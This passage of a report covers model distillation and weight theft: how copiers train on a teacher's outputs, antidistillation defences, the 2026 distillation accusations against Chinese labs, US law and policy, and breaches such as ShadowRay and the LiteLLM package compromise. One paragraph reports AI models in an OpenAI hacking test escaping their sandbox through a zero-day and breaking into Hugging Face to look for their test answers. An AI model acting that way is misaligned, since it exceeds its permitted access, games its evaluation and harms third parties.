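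A copier can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task, and companies have reported copiers doing this. The grades are used for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. A simple program can check a sum, but judging an essay takes a more capable grader, such as the teacher. A student trained this way may never see the teacher's own writing, so altering that writing would not protect the teacher.

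Researchers disagree about how much ability a model gains by training on another model's outputs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes open models trained to imitate commercial ones such as ChatGPT. The imitators picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but they fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. People hired to compare the models had trouble telling the difference. The paper concludes that a company can protect its lead by training a powerful base model, since imitation doesn't make up for a weak one.

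Later attempts to copy models have been more successful. Many newer models produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text generated while working on a task. According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), the O1 Journey project fine-tuned a base model on only tens of thousands of traces, and the resulting model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview.

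Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gains in more detail. They trained small open models on a teacher's solutions to maths questions, using one solution per question and about 8,000 questions for the weaker students. For comparison, they trained models on the same questions by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. The table gives average percentage scores on three sets of maths problems.

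| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

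Distillation helped every student model. The Llama student's jump from 2.2 per cent probably exaggerates the effect, since the same model scored 12 per cent before distillation in another experiment. Part of its gain may have come from learning how to format its answers.

The last two columns show how much a copier who can already do reinforcement learning gains by copying a teacher first. The gain was six or seven points for Llama and Gemma but about one point or less for the Qwen models. Javaheri and colleagues attribute the benefit to distilled students being more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made them solve it more reliably.

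The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 paper was about broad ability, whereas these students were trained and tested on maths. A trace also shows the student how to reach an answer, which a bare answer doesn't. The student's own limits still matter, as the 2023 paper argued. The smallest Qwen student reached only 36 per cent by copying a teacher that scored about 65 per cent on the same tests.

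Learning from a more advanced teacher can make a student model worse. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70 per cent before training and 80 per cent after learning from its usual teacher, but only 54 per cent after learning from a model of a newer generation. The tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered the score of a student that had learned long-winded reasoning. None of the students in these experiments was close to the size of a leading commercial model, so the scores can't show how closely a well-funded attacker could copy one.

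### What protection costs honest users

A provider's simplest defence is to return less detail. Tramèr and colleagues tested what happens when a service returns only its decision, without a probability. The copier then has to search for inputs at which the decision changes, which took about 50 times as many queries for simple models with two possible answers and about 100 times as many for models with more than two. The extra queries would deter some copiers, but a ten-cent attack that needs 50 times as many still costs only about $5. Withholding probabilities also prevents honest customers from telling a confident prediction from a guess.

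Rounding the probabilities is less of a loss to customers, but it also protects the model less. In the recruiting example, a service that rounded to two decimal places would return 0.50, 0.73 and 0.45. The copier would calculate weights of 0.497 and −1.195 instead of 0.5 and −1.2, and would still give the last candidate a 40 per cent chance. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on this kind of attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but copiers still did far better than with decisions without probabilities.

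Removing logit bias would have stopped Carlini and colleagues' attack, but developers use the feature to keep a model's output in a required format. A milder option is to forbid requests that use both logit bias and probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

Companies usually try to protect reasoning models from copying by hiding the reasoning trace and showing a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, none of them its maker's most capable model. They used a weak model to expand the summaries and final answers into full-length reasoning, then trained a student model on the result. In a trial with an open teacher model, this student did worse than one trained on the real traces, but the gap almost vanished after reinforcement learning. Results were similar for the commercial models, though the researchers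 had no full Gemini traces for comparison. They told all three companies before publishing. Summaries still hide some sensitive text and make copying more work, but users can't check the model's full reasoning.

#### Answers that teach badly

Providers can also alter the model's text so that it is still useful to readers but less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced one way to do this. As the model generates text, the service uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate how much each possible next token would help a copy learn. It then favours tokens that would help less but are still fairly likely under the original model.

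These estimates take a lot of computation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less, called Product-of-Experts, which blends the strong model's token probabilities with those of a weaker model. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the strong model gives the first a 90 per cent chance while the weaker one gives it 50 per cent. An equal blend gives it 75 per cent. The blend hides the most about the strong model where that model has learned something the weaker one hasn't.

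Allouah and colleagues also tested an "adaptive" student, which gives more weight to answers that seem likely to help it learn and less to the rest, such as a trace that repeats the word "raiding" over and over. Earlier studies had assumed that the student learns equally from every answer. The adaptive student doesn't need extra queries. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH.

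| Problems | Defence | Service's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

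On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about five. The service's own accuracy also falls by about five points, so honest customers would lose as much accuracy as the adaptive copier, and each answer would take nearly three times as long to generate. On MATH, the service loses less accuracy, but the protection is only about two points.

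Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still works if the copier then uses reinforcement learning. The defence's mildest setting cut a small Qwen student's score from 38 to 35 per cent straight after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on clean and on lightly altered answers both scored about 41 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the defence had broken. But a Qwen student that skipped distillation scored 40 per cent, so copying had given almost no benefit for the defence to remove.

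Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with a Llama student, which did benefit from copying, and this time the protection lasted. The student finished at 28 per cent with clean answers and 22 per cent with lightly altered ones, below the 24 per cent it would have reached without copying. They acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, though they suspect the student may just have had a worse teacher. The defence setting also reduced the teacher's own accuracy by a tenth, which they think few companies would accept.

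Accuracy scores also don't measure some of the damage to users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can make a model switch to another language halfway through reasoning about an English question, even though its final answer is right. This would be a problem for a customer who reads the trace to check the answer. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which stronger protection tends to make the language less natural and often makes the answers less accurate. Visible oddities also help the copier, who can spot the altered traces and filter them out or ask again (Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026).

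All three papers propose methods meant to do less damage, and Hartman and colleagues report that theirs hindered several small student models while preserving the teacher model's performance. These claims need testing against more determined copiers. Javaheri and colleagues say that every earlier study they know of stopped measuring after distillation, before any reinforcement learning.

#### Marks that survive in the student

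A watermark is meant to expose copying after it has happened. The provider makes its model slightly favour certain word choices in a secret pattern that readers won't notice. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preferences, which the provider can then detect by querying the suspect model and running a statistical test on its output. The watermark does not make the student less capable. Keeping the bias slight can limit the harm to honest users, but it also makes the bias harder to detect in a student.

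Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing text often breaks its watermark. A copier would probably remove much of the watermark by having a second model rewrite every answer before training. A copier who expands summaries into full reasoning already does this rewriting. Testing for the watermark also requires access to the suspect model, which a rival may keep for its own use.

#### Looking across queries

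Javaheri and colleagues think providers will do better to look for copying across many requests than to alter each answer, because leaving steps out of a proof would harm a mathematician as much as a copier. A proxy network makes copying harder to spot by dividing the questions among its accounts. To see the pattern, the provider would have to pool all its customers' queries, and Carlini and colleagues warn that this could put the customers' privacy at serious risk.

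## Distillation campaigns against commercial models

Since February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported campaigns to distil their models through large numbers of requests. Most of the accusations are against Chinese companies, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers, which have published only summaries of their request records.

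### Three disclosures in February 2026

On 13 February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning traces, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The article does not name a suspect in the Gemini campaign.

A day earlier, OpenAI had written to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of sending requests through other companies' services to hide where they came from. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek's employees of writing code to access American models. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI believed Chinese groups wanted to recreate its whole process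 for training a model. OpenAI had been suspicious for a year by then, having opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. These accusations describe how DeepSeek gained access but give little indication of how much it took.

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

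DeepSeek's campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges with Claude. Some requests asked Claude to work through reasoning problems, and others asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Others asked it to grade answers against a marking scheme, which would give DeepSeek scores to use in reinforcement learning. The accounts sent matching requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic says it traced the activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request.

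Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which used hundreds of accounts of different types. The exchanges concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

MiniMax generated most of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges on agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic discovered this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing of the requests against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

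The quick switch shows that whoever ran the accounts was watching Anthropic's releases. It is weaker evidence of distillation, because a reseller's ordinary customers would also want the newest model. The links to individual employees are much more specific, but Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot check them.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that groups mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He argued that this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the charge "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI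 theft*, a summary of an Ars Technica article.

On 16 July Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only those companies' flagship models, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Kratsios then said, citing US government information, that Moonshot had distilled one of those flagships, Anthropic's Claude Fable. He also described an internal Moonshot platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models.

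Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge whether the Chinese company had copied his own firm's models in this way (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers said there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

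The public evidence was mainly that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it did so in a significant share of them. A model could learn to do this without any distillation campaign, since Claude's answers are widely posted on the web. Anthropic later claimed that Moonshot was passing customers' requests to Claude, so some people who thought they were questioning K3 may have been talking to Claude itself. Tests on a downloaded copy of K3 would rule that out, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights when Greenblatt published.

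The dates also limit what Moonshot could have done with Fable. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 appeared. If Moonshot gained access only then, it had enough time to fine-tune K3 on Fable's answers but hardly enough to build the whole model around them.

### Anthropic's September figures

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of much larger campaigns. The table gives Anthropic's totals for five of the companies, with daily averages calculated from those totals.

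| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Training its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Answering its own customers and collecting the results |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Answering its own customers and collecting the results |
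| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Collecting and cleaning reasoning traces |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Running its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest Anthropic has measured. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, Google's 100,000 prompts would have taken about 50 minutes. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the companies used the same proxy operators.

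Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used outside coding tools. One of the forwarded sessions exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

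If the forwarding happened as Anthropic describes, the totals overstate how much training data the companies collected. An exchange that Moonshot used to serve a customer counts towards its total of 23 million even if nobody trained a model on it. Agentic work also inflates the figures, because a coding tool may send a new request after every step of a task.

Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company. Because the service sold only Anthropic and OpenAI models and none of MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect training data. That inference is weak, because customers in China can get MiniMax's models directly, so a proxy service run purely for profit would probably concentrate on American models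 too.

### The government's advisory and its mistakes

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

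Some of the details cannot be right. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Claude 3.7 also came out too late for the original R1, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time.

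DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have grouped them under the original names and given the wrong end date. But the mistake affects the most important case, R1, which made DeepSeek famous. Most of this list can't be evidence that DeepSeek built R1 from the answers of American models.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without opening an account or evading any restriction, which would hardly count as extracting the "restricted proprietary functionalities" that the agencies complain of. The agencies may have listed every American model they knew Moonshot had used, in which case the length of the list is little evidence of misconduct. They also include MiniMax's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's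 programming tool, to develop its own software, which may break Anthropic's rules but isn't in itself distillation.

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's September report does not support this. It mentions only one distillation case involving the Fable or Mythos models, and the only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. According to the report, Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus. The agencies may have had better information than Anthropic published, but for DeepSeek and Moonshot they list models and dates without explaining how they know. They may also have relied partly on what the American companies told them, which would make the advisory less independent than it looks.

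### OpenAI's July case

OpenAI published its own account on 30 September. It noticed low-level suspicious activity on 1 July, followed by a surge on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had passed 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI encrypts. They tried to get the models to reproduce that reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

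OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it isn't sure all the activity was related. The company gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. It told his publication, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further information for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply.

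OpenAI described the requests as "not necessarily successful", so the 16,000 are attempts, and the operators may have obtained far fewer traces. The weakness was real, and independent researchers found related ones in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services. They could no longer exploit them after the companies acknowledged their report. The researchers ran their tests in early July, when OpenAI was seeing the first low-volume activity, which is a reason to take seriously OpenAI's doubt that one group was responsible for everything.

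Earlier in September, Anthropic had reported a similar method used over the same months and blamed the same company. That makes OpenAI's attribution more plausible, but the two companies share information about such attacks and may not have reached their conclusions independently.

### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale of a company's effort doesn't establish how good its models would have been without distillation. One way to test the claim is to compare what a company took with what it needed for training.

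The February figure for DeepSeek is 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. If every exchange had become one example, Claude would have supplied about 19 per cent of that set. V3, the base model for R1, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the pre-training data.

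The answers differ so much because fine-tuning takes far less data than pre-training, yet a relatively small number of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour, as in the O1 Journey project. DeepSeek could therefore have gained something important from Claude's outputs while doing nearly all the pre-training without them.

This comparison is only about size. Anthropic does not say when the 150,000 exchanges took place, so they may have come too late for R1, and some were requests for grades that DeepSeek would not have used as examples. DeepSeek says an earlier version of its model wrote about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples. The paper also describes a related model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without fine-tuning examples.

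The comparison favours the agencies more in Alibaba's case. Its 151 million exchanges are about a thousand times DeepSeek's 150,000. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of V3's pre-training data. They also outnumber the fine-tuning examples DeepSeek says it used for R1 by nearly 190 to one, so Alibaba could have discarded 99 per cent of them and still had more. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in reasoning, coding and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

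How much the companies depended on this data is harder to determine. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, small Qwen models that also went through reinforcement learning gained a point or less from copying a teacher model. A large developer that can do its own reinforcement learning might also be able to do without distillation for maths, though perhaps not for agentic work, where a program can't always check the result.

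A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering, algorithms and data. Both accounts appear in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Anthropic was more cautious than the agencies in February, when it said that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

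The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. But buying the data would have added little, since 300 million tokens would cost about $4,800 at the average price that Brucato assumed for Claude 2. American companies had already paid the large cost of building the models.

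Several of these companies probably used American models to improve their own in the later stages of training, and Alibaba may have done so on a very large scale. The evidence does not support the agencies' broader "critical core" claim. Testing that claim would require comparing the companies' models with versions that were never trained on American models' answers, which nobody outside the companies can do.

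### What the accused say

The Chinese government has called the American companies' accusations "groundless". In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. According to a US official, the Chinese side described distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where companies had stolen intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

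Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, many of which openly describe training on American models' answers. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Neither the university nor Alibaba responded to Reuters.

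These papers are useful because they come from the people who did the work, not their rivals. They confirm that researchers at Alibaba trained models on OpenAI's answers, but they are not evidence of fake accounts or stolen cards. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original research. Reuters found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

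The American developers that complain of distillation trained their own models on huge numbers of web pages and books, mostly without asking the authors. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. An American developer can reply that it didn't train on a direct competitor's product, though many authors would say that AI-written text now competes with theirs. Given this history, these companies will find it hard to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself, but they can still object when someone uses a stolen card or a false name to get that output.

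### How providers spot a campaign

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is not suspicious, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Repetition alone isn't enough to identify a distillation campaign. The recruiting firm's tool sends the same system prompt with every CV, so its account would also look highly repetitive. But the firm sends its requests from one account, or a few that it openly owns, and has a product that explains them. Repetition is more suspicious when the accounts appear unrelated but share a payment method, as DeepSeek's allegedly did.

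The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. Most new customers start with a few trial requests, but attackers open new accounts to replace banned ones and use them heavily from the start. The agencies also suggest comparing each account's usage with what its subscription would normally support, because the Chinese companies allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

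Per-account volume limits would catch some campaigns much more easily than others. At its peak, Alibaba averaged about 850 exchanges a day from each account, which is a lot for one person. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests averaged fewer than six a day for each of its 5,380 accounts, and in OpenAI's case the average was four requests per user over two days. Only the pattern across accounts could have exposed the last two campaigns.

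Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting against them all together. It has also trained classifiers to separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, and it can require users to prove their identity. To protect the models themselves, it has Claude summarise its reasoning and restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that Anthropic has increased the separation between its older and newer models.

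This kind of investigation involves reading customers' text closely. Anthropic's September report describes a user who was analysing surveillance footage of one person, and an engineer who revealed working credentials from several major Chinese companies. Neither appears to have known that Anthropic would receive the material. An honest customer whose account looks suspicious could face the same scrutiny.

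#### The three recommended actions

The agencies recommend that American companies improve their detection, share what they find with one another, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training.

Sharing information makes sense because the campaigns spread their requests across several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. A group that looks small to both OpenAI and Anthropic may turn out to be large when the two companies compare records. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging information about copying in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and OpenAI gave the forum its findings on the July campaign.

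Altering answers is riskier because distillers are rare among a provider's customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to a campaign, and the provider's classifier flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 honest customers, so about two-thirds of the accounts receiving worse answers would belong to honest customers.

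A customer whose account is closed knows about it and can appeal, but one who gets subtly worse answers may never find out. The recruiting firm, for example, might reject good candidates for months because of faulty scores. The agencies say that the Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect this defence, so the distillers might notice the change before honest customers do. A provider could reduce the harm by altering answers only when it has strong evidence from several sources, but with that evidence it could usually close the accounts instead. Altered answers are most useful where closing an account would prompt the operator to open another.

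### What the law covers

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. A company that breaks these terms can lose its account and face a claim for breach of contract. The provider would have to prove who was behind the false names and then enforce any judgment, perhaps in China. Contracts bind only those who agree to them, so if SenseTime bought its transcripts from a vendor, as Anthropic says, it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations.

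Trade-secret law might reach further. In the United States, it prohibits obtaining valuable information by improper means, such as misrepresentation, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep that information secret. It allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. Answers that a company sends to any paying customer are unlikely to qualify as secrets, but hidden reasoning is more likely to, because the provider encrypts or summarises it. A court might also treat the use of false accounts as misrepresentation. US copyright law offers less help because it protects only work with a human author. Using stolen cards and keys is a crime regardless of what the thief does with the model's answers.

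The US government has mostly responded with warnings and offers of help. Kratsios's April memo set out plans to share information about foreign campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Commentators at Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to use sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to export certain goods to the foreign organisations on that list. Zhou reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese developer of open models to it over distillation.

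Congress had not passed a law on distillation by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. Two House members, one from each party, introduced it on 22 October, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would help, since Chinese developers have also been asking their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

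The government has gone further on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including one that allegedly helped to supply restricted chips to China. The rule could limit distillation indirectly, because a company still needs a great deal of computing power to train a large model on the answers it has collected, but it does not stop anyone from collecting those answers.

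## Breaking into the systems that hold the model

An intruder who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces an approximation at best. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weight files. Developers find the architecture even harder to keep secret than the weights.

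RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get at a model's weights. Most are familiar from older computer crime and espionage, and they range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Only five are specific to AI: extraction, distillation, flaws in machine-learning software, sabotage of the components that developers build with, and prompts that make a model run an attacker's code. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, and they usually need several in a row, as in the kill chain.

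### Servers that anyone can reach

Developers spread large jobs across a cluster, a group of computers that work together. Many use Ray, an open-source program that divides a job among the machines. Ray's designers expected clusters to be on private networks, so by default its control interface did not require a password. If an owner leaves that interface open to the internet, a stranger can take over the cluster by submitting a job, because a job can contain any code.

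In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters for at least seven months and had compromised hundreds of them, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Some intruders mined cryptocurrency on the expensive processors. They could also reach other material on the clusters, which in some cases included database passwords, cloud credentials and models the owners were working on. Oligo did not report that anyone had taken a leading developer's weights this way. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, in which captured clusters automatically attacked others. It also found more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, a count of possible targets, not break-ins.

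Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that the missing password was a vulnerability, because its documentation told users to keep clusters on a trusted network. Some security scanners skip disputed flaws, so owners who scanned their systems may have received no warning. Anyscale later released a tool that checks whether a cluster is exposed, and added a login that owners have to turn on. As with Ollama servers, owners are safer keeping the cluster off the public internet.

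### From a stolen login to the weights

If the weights aren't on an open server, an intruder may start with an employee. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores passwords. The breach began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software. A fix had been available for more than two years, but patching every machine in LastPass's offices would not have updated that computer.

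An ordinary employee's login probably won't give an intruder access to the model's weights, so the intruder searches the first machine for other credentials, uses them to get into a second, and continues until one of the stolen accounts has access. RAND recommends that staff log in to sensitive systems with a physical security key as well as a password, because an intruder who has copied the password still lacks the key.

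In July 2026 OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment's only permitted link to the outside was a program for fetching software packages. The models found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the program's makers, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and found a way to run code on its servers. Hugging Face said the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

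Credentials stolen from a model hub can put other companies at risk too. An attacker with a publisher's login could replace a popular model with an altered one, and firms that trust the publisher would download it.

### Code that developers borrow

A program's dependencies are the packages of other people's code that it needs to run, and each of those may have dependencies of its own. One compromised package can therefore reach thousands of companies that have never heard of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts rated attacks through software packages as highly feasible even for amateurs. Tampering with hardware is much harder, because the attacker needs physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

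LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many providers' models through one interface, so a computer that runs it may hold API keys for several providers. In March 2026 attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The added code searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and keys, and sent them to the attackers. In one version, the code ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The maintainers believe the attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's automated build process, and through it obtained the credentials for publishing new versions.

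PyPI withdrew the altered versions within hours, but programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so that was long enough to affect many computers. Download counts don't show how many credentials the attackers obtained. Anyone who installed an altered version has to replace every secret that was on the machine.

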